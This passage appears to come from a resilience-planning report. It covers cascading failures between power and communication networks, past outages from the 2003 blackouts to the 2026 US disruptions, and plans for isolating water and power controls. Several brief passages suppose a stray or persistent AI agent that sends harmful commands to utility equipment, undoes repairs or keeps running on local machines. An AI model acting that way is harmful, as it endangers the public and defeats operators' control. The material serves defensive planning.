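About 12 seconds later, the remaining lines into Italy had shut off automatically, and the country had lost roughly 6,400 megawatts of imports. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. But the voltage in the north had already collapsed, and 21 of 50 large thermal generating units shut down early. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the grid's frequency had dropped from its normal 50 hertz to 47.5, the level at which generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the whole system went down.

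This sequence did not require the communication networks to fail. At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, a telecoms network became unavailable and the national control centre in Rome could no longer monitor the Florence area and northern Rome. At 08:50 it could no longer monitor Naples and Palermo either. UCTE judged that the earlier loss had little effect on restoration time but the later ones complicated work in the centre and south. Control rooms there had trouble switching equipment remotely and had to send crews to key substations. The last customers got their power back after more than 18 hours.

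Rosato and colleagues, whom Buldyrev and colleagues cite for their version, also place the feedback in the "restore phase". The stronger version still spread. *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (2015), for example, says that communication failures set off the cascade that left half the country without electricity. The inquiry's timeline deserves more weight because it draws on data from the grid operators of five countries. It supports the point from the toy town example that a dead exchange makes a substation harder to restart, but it provides little evidence that the collapse passed back and forth between two networks.

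Communication between the Swiss and Italian operators probably mattered. The Swiss later said they had told Rome about the overloaded line during the 03:11 call, but the Italians said they had not been told.

### Power flow and protection settings

The Italian case also shows why a map of connections is a poor guide to how a grid fails. When a line trips, its power shifts at once to other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. In a model based on connections alone, failures pass only between neighbours or partners. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures of connection with simulated blackout sizes and found only a mild correlation for individual simulations.

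Protection settings also affect how a failure spreads. In 2003, cautious settings on some Italian generators disconnected about 620 megawatts before the frequency reached 47.5 hertz, when the grid needed every unit. A connection map would not distinguish this event from one ten years earlier, when most of the same grid survived a sudden loss of 4,100 megawatts of imports because the voltage stayed stable.

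Even the main conclusion of Buldyrev and colleagues can reverse once a model includes power flow. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated the 2,383-node Polish grid alongside a communication network of similar layout. The simulations removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link.

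When the communication equipment had reliable batteries, more links between the communication network and the grid made the grid sturdier, because the control room could see overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines tripped. Links still helped when communication nodes tended to fail with the local power. They did harm only when generators and customers dropped off the grid as soon as their communication node failed, a design that Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, every added link between the networks made failures worse.

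An operator can tell which of these cases its site resembles by checking what each generator or pump does when its data link fails. A machine that holds its last setting gives staff time to reach it, while one that stops at once passes the failure on to whatever depends on it.

The simulated communication networks either carry correct commands or carry none. However, an intruder or a stray AI agent might send wrong commands through a fully working network. The links that help a control room stop a cascade could then also help start one, and Korkali and colleagues did not estimate that risk.

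### Models that include reduced operation

Real equipment often works poorly without failing completely, so *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) gives each component three possible states: 2 for full operation, 1 for reduced operation and 0 for none. Roy and colleagues used data from a power utility in the American Southwest to make the communication network in their model, the Modified Implicative Interdependency Model (MIIM), realistic.

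Three kinds of rule determine a component's state:

- If it needs all its inputs, it takes the lowest of their states.
- If any one of several supplies will do, it takes the highest.
- If it collects data from many sources, it works fully only when all of them do, fails only when all of them fail, and otherwise runs at a reduced level.

After the toy town's substation fails, the grid is at 0 but the generator is running at 2, so the pumping station's power supply is at 2. If the data link is working poorly, at 1, the station also runs at 1 because it needs both power and data. In MIIM's predecessor, a component either worked or failed. In the version that *On the Entity Hardening Problem in Multi-layered Interdependent Networks* (2014) describes, it failed one step after losing its support.

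The simulation applies the rules repeatedly until no state changes. Roy and colleagues report that MIIM predicts the state of a damaged system more accurately than its predecessor. The planner still needs the sheet of paper, because the rules include a substation battery as another source of power without specifying how many hours it lasts.

Two 2026 studies, *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* and the work of Ganbold and colleagues discussed earlier, used records of real American outages to choose the starting damage. Both ran MIIM on a standard 118-bus test grid that engineers use to compare methods, rather than on the grids where the outages occurred.

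Ganbold and colleagues grouped the worst-hit counties into 21 regions and ran 30 simulations for each. Three regions accounted for 54.4% of the total impact, after weighting for how often severe outages recurred. These regions also had the most counties, and the number of counties determined how many nodes were damaged at the start, so the set-up partly explains their large share.

Their test of protective measures is more useful to a planner. They held one component at full operation, ran the cascade again and measured the improvement. Protecting certain power nodes helped most. Protecting some communication nodes on a ring made almost no difference, because traffic could go round the other way. Protecting gateways with no alternative route helped more. Twelve of their top fifteen candidates also appeared in a ranking based on connections alone, though mostly in a different position. Planners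 can therefore use a simple map of connections to draw up a reasonable first list of sites to examine, even though they can't use it to predict a blackout.

Checking every combination of failures takes a lot of computing. *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power–Communication Networks* (Roy and Hylviu, 2026) describes a faster substitute for MIIM, trained on 10,446 combinations of one to four failures. It screened cases about 158 times faster. On combinations held back from training, its severity ranking had a correlation of 0.849 with MIIM's, where 1 would mean the same order.

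The substitute matched MIIM less closely at the top of the list, where a planner would look first. Its top ten included only three of MIIM's ten most critical components, and it ranked a measuring device 247th that MIIM had ranked fourth. Roy and Hylviu recommend using the substitute for broad screening and MIIM to check the final choices. They judged the substitute by its agreement with MIIM, so their results don't show that either method would have predicted a real outage.

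### Planning with incomplete data

These models are better suited to comparing options, such as a larger battery at the exchange and another tank of diesel at the depot, and none can predict how many homes in a town will lose power next winter. If one option does better under several sets of assumptions, a planner can choose it with some confidence, even if all the predicted times are wrong.

Missing data is often a bigger problem than the choice of model. *SPARC* notes that an internet facility and its grid operator arrange privately which substation feeds the facility, and some grid operators publish no maps at all. Rosato and colleagues complained in 2008 that infrastructure owners treat technical data as confidential. Both their study and one by Buldyrev and colleagues therefore linked each internet node to the nearest point on the power network. That guess could be dangerous in a local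 plan, because two exchanges that look independent on the map may draw power from the same substation.

An estimate of how long a service would keep running will be too pessimistic if planners miss a backup, and too optimistic if they miss a dependency, because an extra need can only make the service fail sooner. Planners are more likely to miss dependencies, since operators know what equipment they have bought but may never have had to go a day without the phone network.

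When a figure is uncertain, the planner can run the calculation with a low and a high value. If the batteries at the toy town's exchange last between 2 and 12 hours, the depot closes between hours 12 and 22. Until someone checks the batteries, the town should plan for the depot to close at hour 12.

Local planners also have an advantage over researchers, because they can ask the operators directly. An operator can say that an exchange would stop eight hours after a particular substation failed without revealing its cable routes. Operators may be more willing to share a number of hours than a network diagram, and the calculation needs only the hours. A planner with an inventory of shared software and suppliers can also start the calculation with several sites failing at once. The finished sheet would be useful to an attacker, so it is best kept on paper, in a few numbered copies.

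## Checking the plan against past outages

A planner who has estimated when each service would stop can compare those estimates with real outages. It helps to record the same five facts about each outage: what triggered it, how it spread, how many people or machines it affected, how long restoration took, and what ended it. Official inquiries into grid failures usually cover these in great detail. For software failures, most of the figures come from the companies involved.

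| Outage | Trigger | How it spread | Reach | Restoration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Power lines touched trees while a utility's alarm software was down | Lines overloaded and shut off one after another | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days; rolling blackouts in Ontario for over a week | Operators rebuilt the grid with help from areas that still had power |
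| NotPetya, June 2017 | A tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software | By itself, through company networks | Computers in 65 countries | Ten days to a month at large victims | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their computers |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | Straight from the supplier to its customers | About 8.5 million computers | About ten days for 99% of them | The supplier withdrew the update; staff repaired many machines by hand |
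| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage rose too fast to control | Generators disconnected to protect themselves | About 60 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Operators rebuilt the grid with power from France and Morocco |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | A router installation at one site | Messages flooded the network | 17 of 22 control centres; over 18,000 flights | Under 5 hours for departures, 3 days for schedules | The contractor blocked two sites |

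### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and nobody there noticed. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) dates the last valid alarm to 14:14. The operators heard no alarms after that and assumed the grid was fine.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines shut off after touching overgrown trees. All three were carrying less than their rated load. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their own screens. Technicians restarted the failed server at 15:08 without asking the control room whether the alarms had come back. No operator told them that anything was wrong until 15:42.

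Just before 16:06 a fourth line overloaded, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down, and 61,800 megawatts of demand had no supply. The Task Force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout, but operators have no reason to black out part of a city if they don't see an emergency.

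The alarm's silent failure is more relevant to AI planning than the trees, which also set off the Italian blackout six weeks later. As utilities hand monitoring to AI tools, staff need a way to find out that a tool has stopped. One cheap way is to have the tool send a test message every few minutes, with a separate bell that rings if the message doesn't arrive.

Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. A site with the median American generator would have needed a fuel delivery before power returned.

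### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya was malware disguised as ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays. Victims who paid could not recover their files, because NotPetya's makers had left no workable way to unscramble them. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers with taking part in this and other attacks. The attackers tampered with an update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used, and the malware then spread by itself using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

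The attack targeted Ukraine, but a multinational with one infected office there could lose computers on every continent. Microsoft reported infections in Ukraine and 64 other countries, including Russia. No international inquiry followed, so the size of the damage is known mainly from individual victims.

The shipping company Maersk was one of the largest victims of the NotPetya malware. Its chairman said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that staff had handled about 80% of the normal volume by improvising in the meantime. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) describes how close the rebuilding came to failing. The malware had wiped almost every copy of the directory that controls who may log in to Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had knocked it offline before the malware arrived. Any company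 can get the same protection by keeping a copy offline.

According to the indictment, a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost important clinical systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month. Planning for an attack that disables office systems for two weeks is therefore not enough. A month would be a safer assumption for payroll, billing and records, even if the pumps and generators are back much sooner.

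### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small update that made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. According to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident: Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the software then read memory past the end of the data, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they never made the software read the 21st item.

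CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected users included airlines, hospitals, banks and some American emergency call centres. Many of the computers crashed again each time they started, before they could download a repair. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a long recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

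CrowdStrike corrected the fault in little more than an hour, but recovery took ten days. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the backlog.

An operator can estimate its recovery time with simple arithmetic. If 10,000 computers need 15 minutes each, the work takes 2,500 hours. Fifty technicians would need 50 hours each, or about six working days, plus travel time between sites. Most organisations would want to know in advance which 200 machines to repair on the first morning.

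### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Most large blackouts develop when the grid is short of power or its lines are overloaded. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout of 28 April 2025 as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Some Spanish generators were absorbing it when rising voltage made them disconnect to prevent damage. Each disconnection reduced the absorption and pushed the voltage higher, so more generators disconnected.

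The main losses came within 20 seconds:

- 12:32:57: 355 megawatts in Granada.
- 12:33:16: 727 megawatts in Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: 928 megawatts across five provinces.

At 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Emergency systems in Spain and Portugal automatically cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power. It could not stop this cascade because it left lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

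ENTSO-E found a combination of causes. Spain's rules sometimes allowed 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, against 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. About 42% of the reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect it.

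This complicates the case for more manual control as protection against hackers or a rogue AI. A hand-operated switch is hard to attack remotely, but nobody can use it within 20 seconds. Manual control suits pumps and valves that can wait a few minutes, but a grid also needs automatic protection that works without an outside network.

Phone service faded as batteries ran down. The blackout also disrupted emergency systems, metros, traffic lights and air traffic control, according to Euronews (2025). Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that 30,000 to 35,000 passengers had to leave stranded trains. Cash machines stopped working, and shop staff recorded cash sales with pen and paper.

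Engineers energised a line from France at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04, according to ENTSO-E's restoration timeline. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 the next day. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had every substation live by 04:00 and was meeting 99.95% of demand by 07:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls this fast for an outage of this size. Planners should hesitate to treat 16 hours as typical, because France and Morocco both had power to spare and nobody was trying to stop the repair.

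### The United States, November 2026

Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, report disruptions on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November. The disruptions affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others.

The run began with Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to mailboxes. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another Microsoft service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding under the extra load. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant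 July bug* (2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) puts its length at almost 24 hours. Because the defect had been dormant since July, an operator that checks only recent updates could miss the cause of a failure like this.

A day later the FAA stopped departures across the country. FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the trouble started when a contractor's technician in Arkansas forced through a second attempt to install a router after the first had failed. He said messages then flooded the network and overloaded old copper lines (Mitchell, 2026, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*).

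Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, cites FAA figures of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and instability at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m., and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the contractor blocked two sites from the network. Airlines needed much longer to get aircraft and crews back into place. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

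The contractor blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The manufacturer says its device worked as the installer had configured it. Either way, the FAA had to find the source while the flood continued. The transportation secretary ordered the ground stop because nobody could be sure that flying was safe, so part of the disruption was deliberate.

Officials found no link between the outages and no sign of an attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the FBI's deputy director saw no indication of malicious activity in any of them, and that the homeland security secretary was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not responsible. The secretary had earlier suggested on television that AI might be responsible. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) also mentions a security breach involving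 JPMorgan customer data in those weeks, which the officials' finding does not cover.

These statements came within days of the events, whereas ENTSO-E's panel took almost 11 months to explain the 28 April blackout. The details of the statements could still change, but the accounts of the router and the Microsoft defect are specific enough to make a hidden attack unlikely.

AI may have played an indirect part. The director of national intelligence told Congress that organisations were patching and upgrading systems faster because of advances in computing. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had contributed to some of the outages. This account is second-hand and doesn't specify which outages they meant, but it is the most direct evidence so far that the rush to patch has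 begun to cause failures as well as prevent them.

### Why the average blackout is a poor guide

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail: very large blackouts are rare, but far more common than you would expect from the average size. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) analysed 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. The average one cut off about 254,000 customers, and the largest 7.5 million. If sizes had followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the odds of any one blackout being that large would have been less than one in a trillion.

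Blackouts that cut off more than roughly 230,000 customers fit a power law. The chance that one exceeds size S is proportional to S^−1.3, so a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times as rare. On that curve, the largest tenth of these blackouts account for about 59% of the customers cut off by all of them.

In *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern in 15 years of North American records. They proposed that it arises because growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits, a blackout leads to upgrades, and demand then catches up. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, but a planner can use the pattern without knowing its cause.

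A single large blackout can shift an average from such data considerably. The 2003 blackout, which came the year after the record ended, cut off about 20 million customers, assuming 2.5 people per customer. Adding it to the 211 blackouts in the record raises their average size by more than a third. A town that sizes its reserves for the average blackout will be ready for most blackouts, but not for those that do much of the harm. Ofcom's figure for how long most British power cuts last is a weak guide for the same reason, because it counts outages without weighing their consequences.

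*Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found no significant correlation between a blackout's size and its duration in records from 1984 to 2006, so a local planner can't assume that a small blackout will be short.

Extending the curve to a worldwide power failure gives only a rough estimate of how often one would happen. Such a failure would affect eight billion people, 160 times the 50 million affected in 2003. Clauset and colleagues give the exponent an uncertainty of 0.3 either way, so a worldwide failure would be between 160 and about 3,400 times as rare as the 2003 blackout. If North America has a blackout like that one every 25 years, a worldwide failure would happen once every 4,000 to 84,000 years.

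Even that range is too narrow to trust. Some other curves fit the 211 blackouts about as well, including ones that drop faster for the largest blackouts. More importantly, the world has no single grid that a cascade could spread across. In 2025 the failure stopped near the French border, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

That boundary would not help against a cause that reaches many separate grids at once, such as a flaw in shared software or an attack on several continents. Past blackout records contain almost no such events, so planners cannot use them to estimate the probability of one or to show that it is negligible. They have to justify a plan for a worldwide failure with other arguments.

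### How far these cases match an AI-caused failure

| Outage | Scenario class it resembles | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| North America 2003 | Loss of an AI service, because staff relied on software that stopped silently | The lost tool was a simple alarm system, not AI |
| NotPetya | AI-assisted attack | The malware did not adapt when victims rebuilt |
| CrowdStrike | Faulty change | The supplier found the cause quickly and published a repair |
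| Spain and Portugal 2025 | Deliberate shut-off, in its effects only | Engineers could restore power as soon as they were able |
| US air traffic 2026 | Faulty change; also a mild form of deliberate shut-off | The stop lasted hours, and other networks kept working |
| Microsoft 2026 | Faulty change | Email stopped, but physical equipment did not |

The air traffic failure also partly resembles a stray agent, because a machine kept causing trouble until people found and blocked it. But the router had no goal and didn't try to get around the block. None of the cases resembles a persistent AI. NotPetya comes closest in the damage it did, but its makers didn't return to attack each rebuilt server.

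In most of these outages, the cause had stopped acting before the main repair began. Once the trees had tripped the lines or CrowdStrike had withdrawn its file, engineers could restart equipment without worrying that something would undo their work. An active intruder can undo repairs, a risk Ukrainian grid operators faced when hackers took over their controls in 2015.

In each of these outages, help also came from places that still worked. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, Maersk recovered essential data from an untouched office in Ghana, and CrowdStrike's customers could read the repair instructions on their phones. Staff who spent a week rebuilding computers could still buy food and fuel, because the rest of the world worked normally. Venezuela's 2019 blackout is a better guide to conditions without that support, because it lasted for days in a country already short of many goods.

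Planners lack experience with longer failures, so their data has gaps too. As Skinner notes, a 2018 study by America's National Infrastructure Advisory Council considered outages "beyond modern experience" and found that nobody understood well how long different services could run without electricity.

A planner can explore these conditions by changing one detail of an old case at a time. In the CrowdStrike example, fixing 10,000 computers took 50 technicians 50 hours each. If filling stations have no power and half the technicians cannot get to work, the rest need 100 hours each. If the phone network is also down, nobody can read out a recovery key over the phone, so the keys must already be on paper at each site.

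## Cutting vital systems off from networks and running them by hand

When an intruder or a stray AI agent operates a utility's equipment through a network, staff can stop it by disconnecting the equipment. They then have to keep water or electricity flowing without their usual remote controls. Isolation means disconnecting vital systems, the smallest set an operator needs to keep delivering its critical service, from all other networks while the service continues. Power companies in Ukraine had to improvise something close to this in 2015, as did many American waterworks in July 2026. There is no sign that AI played a part in either attack, but a utility would need much the same skills in an attack that involved AI.

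### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, staff at three regional power companies in Ukraine watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the intruders shut down substations and changed the operators' passwords to lock them out. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers, disabling devices that connected substations to the control room, cutting a control centre's backup power and swamping a call centre with fake calls.

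The SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that the companies restored power by sending staff to the substations to switch them from automatic to manual control and close the breakers by hand. One company had reconnected all of its 80,000 affected customers by 18:56, less than three and a half hours after the attack began. Elsewhere it took up to six hours. E&E News notes that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, which a newer grid might lack.

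Electricity was back that evening, but the worst-hit companies ran by hand for months because they could not trust their networks. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, say in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies went without automation for almost a year. They attribute the six-hour recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand, because lightning and broken equipment had given them practice, and they think people often mistake it for a success of cyber defence. The SANS Institute warned at the time that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

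### Minnesota, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with the controls of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the well and the treatment plant shut down. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, report that for a time the town had only the water in its tower. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that the town asked residents to use less water, and that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost communications between its water facilities until the afternoon of 28 July, but crews kept the system running and water levels held.

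The figure of 30 makes the damage sound worse than it was because the state counted every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water. By 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported similar incidents, and The Hacker News (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Nine systems in Michigan had trouble, but all of them kept operating safely while local staff dealt with it, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept going by switching to manual procedures. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attack, according to several officials cited in The Philadelphia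 Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), but the FBI had not publicly named a culprit by mid-August.

Braham's water tower was full enough to give its workers some time, and they had a pump they could run by hand. Many small towns could probably manage that for an afternoon. Governments have begun to ask operators to keep it up for months, which is much harder.

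### What CI Fortify asks for

CI Fortify is an Australian programme that other governments have since joined. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, asked operators of critical infrastructure to develop the ability both to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services and to rebuild those systems quickly and completely.

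CISA launched an American version in May 2026. It aims for operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology. The law firm Crowell & Moring says cloud-hosted tools and remote monitoring may be unavailable. Cloud-hosted tools would include most AI services, so an operator that meets the American target has also prepared for losing them.

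On 28 July, a day after the attacks in Minnesota, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand released a joint guide to isolating critical infrastructure (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) summarises its steps. The guide tells operators to consider how they would run in isolation for "an extended period" but doesn't specify how long. Australia's target of three months is therefore still the most specific.

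The three-month figure is meant to make companies plan, not to forecast how long an attack would last. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the Australian agency, says a company can disconnect its billing system for a week or two without much harm, but three months will hurt, so companies have to work out how they would stay in business. The figure also gives them time to make longer-term plans if the crisis lasts six months. The agencies had state-backed hackers in mind, but the target happens to match the three-month network shut-off in the second planning case described earlier.

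### The six steps

The joint guide sets out six steps, illustrated here with a waterworks:

1. Identify the vital systems. The pumps, the chemical dosing equipment and their controllers are vital, but the customer database is not.
2. Identify critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and set a target for what they need, for example in litres per day.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack, so that staff can cut off one group without losing the rest.
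4. Map every connection to the vital systems and mark where staff could cut it. Suppliers' remote access, cloud services, mobile and satellite links, and other utilities all belong on the map.
5. Build the points at which staff will disconnect.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

People may disagree over step 1. Hutchison expects some companies to call a system vital because the business relies on it, even though water would still flow without it. A company could also overlook a system that the pumps need because it sits in the office network. Step 2 works better for electricity than for water. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy utilities can choose to supply one customer rather than another when capacity is short, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way. A waterworks that wanted to prioritise a hospital might have to deliver water to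 it by tanker.

Step 5 takes the most money and time. The guide calls vital systems physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with any other network. It calls them isolated once staff have disconnected them and they continue to work. If a pumping station's controls share a network switch with the office computers, a technician who unplugs that switch to keep out an intruder also cuts off the pumps. Operators therefore need to separate the systems before they have to isolate them. Backup batteries, generators and cooling belong on the vital side as well. Otherwise an intruder in the office network could switch them off, much as the attackers in Ukraine did at a control centre.

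### Log-ins, clocks and one-way links

Control systems that look separate may still depend on services in the office network. The joint guide lists log-in directories, the name service that translates a computer's name into its network address, digital certificates, shared storage, backups and time signals. If the log-in directory runs on an office server, operators who disconnect from the office network may be unable to log in to their control screens. The remedy is to run a local copy of each service inside the network that controls the equipment.

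Some of these faults would take weeks to appear. Windows networks normally reject a log-in from a computer whose clock is more than five minutes out. A clock that drifts by four seconds a day reaches that limit after 75 days, so a weekend test would not reveal the problem. Certificates expire on fixed dates. TechInformed lists licensing among the hurdles to isolation, since some programs stop working if they cannot check their licence online. An operator with spare equipment could look for such faults by disconnecting it, setting its clock forward three months and seeing what stops working.

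Cutting every link also stops useful information from getting out. A data diode lets data through in one direction only, for instance by having a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other. A waterworks with a diode could keep sending tank levels to its office, while nothing in the office could reach the pumps. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA recommended diodes for "monitoring only" access rather than software settings, which an intruder may be able to change. But many programs wait for a reply before sending more data, and a diode blocks the reply. The joint guide warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt the equipment it is supposed to protect, and tells operators to get specialist advice.

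### A five-stage plan for a water company

Hutchison calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". The joint guide recommends isolating in stages and gives a five-stage example for an imaginary electricity transmission company. The table adapts it to an imaginary water company that supplies 60,000 people from one treatment works and nine pumping stations. The guide leaves each operator to set its own triggers, so the triggers in the table are invented, as are the costs and staffing figures.

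| Stage | What staff disconnect | Trigger | Cost | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the controls from outside the company's buildings | A government agency warns of attacks on water companies | Engineers and suppliers must drive in to fix faults | One engineer on site at nights and weekends |
| 2 | Access to the controls from office desks | A company with the same equipment reports an intrusion | Engineers work only from the control room; planned changes wait | One engineer in the control room by day |
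| 3 | All links between office systems and controls | Staff find an intruder in the office network | Readings and work orders go on paper; bills rely on estimates | Two clerks by day |
| 4 | Less important links to other utilities' controls | A connected utility finds an intruder in its controls | The companies arrange water transfers by phone | One person on the phone at all hours |
| 5 | Everything else, including links to pumping stations | A pump or valve does something nobody ordered | Crews run the stations by hand, without central alarms | Five more people on duty at all hours |

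The number of staff needed for stage 5 depends on how quickly a tank could run dry or overflow. Suppose this would happen about eight hours after someone left a pump at the wrong setting, so a crew checks each station every six hours. If a visit takes an hour, including the drive, one crew can cover six stations, and nine stations need two crews. With two people in each crew and one more at the treatment works, the company needs five extra people on duty day and night, or 840 hours of work a week.

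Fourteen people working 60-hour weeks could do that work for a fortnight, but few people could keep up those hours for three months. At 40 hours a week, the company needs 21 people, or about 25 to allow for holidays and illness. At £30 an hour, 13 weeks of this would cost roughly £330,000. Finding the workers may be harder than paying them, because a company of this size is unlikely to have 25 spare people who can run a pumping station. It could train office staff whose usual work stops at stage 3. It could also install bigger tanks, and if these allowed nine hours between visits, one crew would be enough.

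Waiting for the trigger at each stage is risky if the attack is fast. In 2015 the attackers needed about 20 people and 45 minutes to cause the blackouts. By the following year, Lee and Conway write, they had built software that could do the same work in 45 seconds. Control-room staff could not work through five stages in that time, and AI tools could make attacks even faster. The early stages are therefore worth taking on a warning alone, particularly as staff can reverse them in minutes if the warning proves false. The plan also has to let staff go straight to stage 5.

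The joint guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss a dependence on another. Operators should also keep a paper copy of the plan. Once the links are down, staff need to keep checking that they stay down, which they can do by regularly trying to reach the controls from the office network. If an attempt succeeds, someone has missed a connection or made a new one.

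### Rebuilding from trusted backups

Disconnecting a network takes away an intruder's remote control, but it doesn't remove anything the intruder has already installed or changed. An AI agent running in a distant data centre would lose contact with a utility's pumps, but malware or a small AI model on the utility's own computers could keep working. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised having contingency plans that assume the control system is working against safe operation.

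Under CI Fortify, the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to rebuild vital systems as well as isolate them. It tells them to keep offline, tested copies of the software, settings and procedures for every vital system, and to decide in advance what spare equipment they need and where to store it. The rebuilt system can be much simpler than the normal one and may rely partly on manual work.

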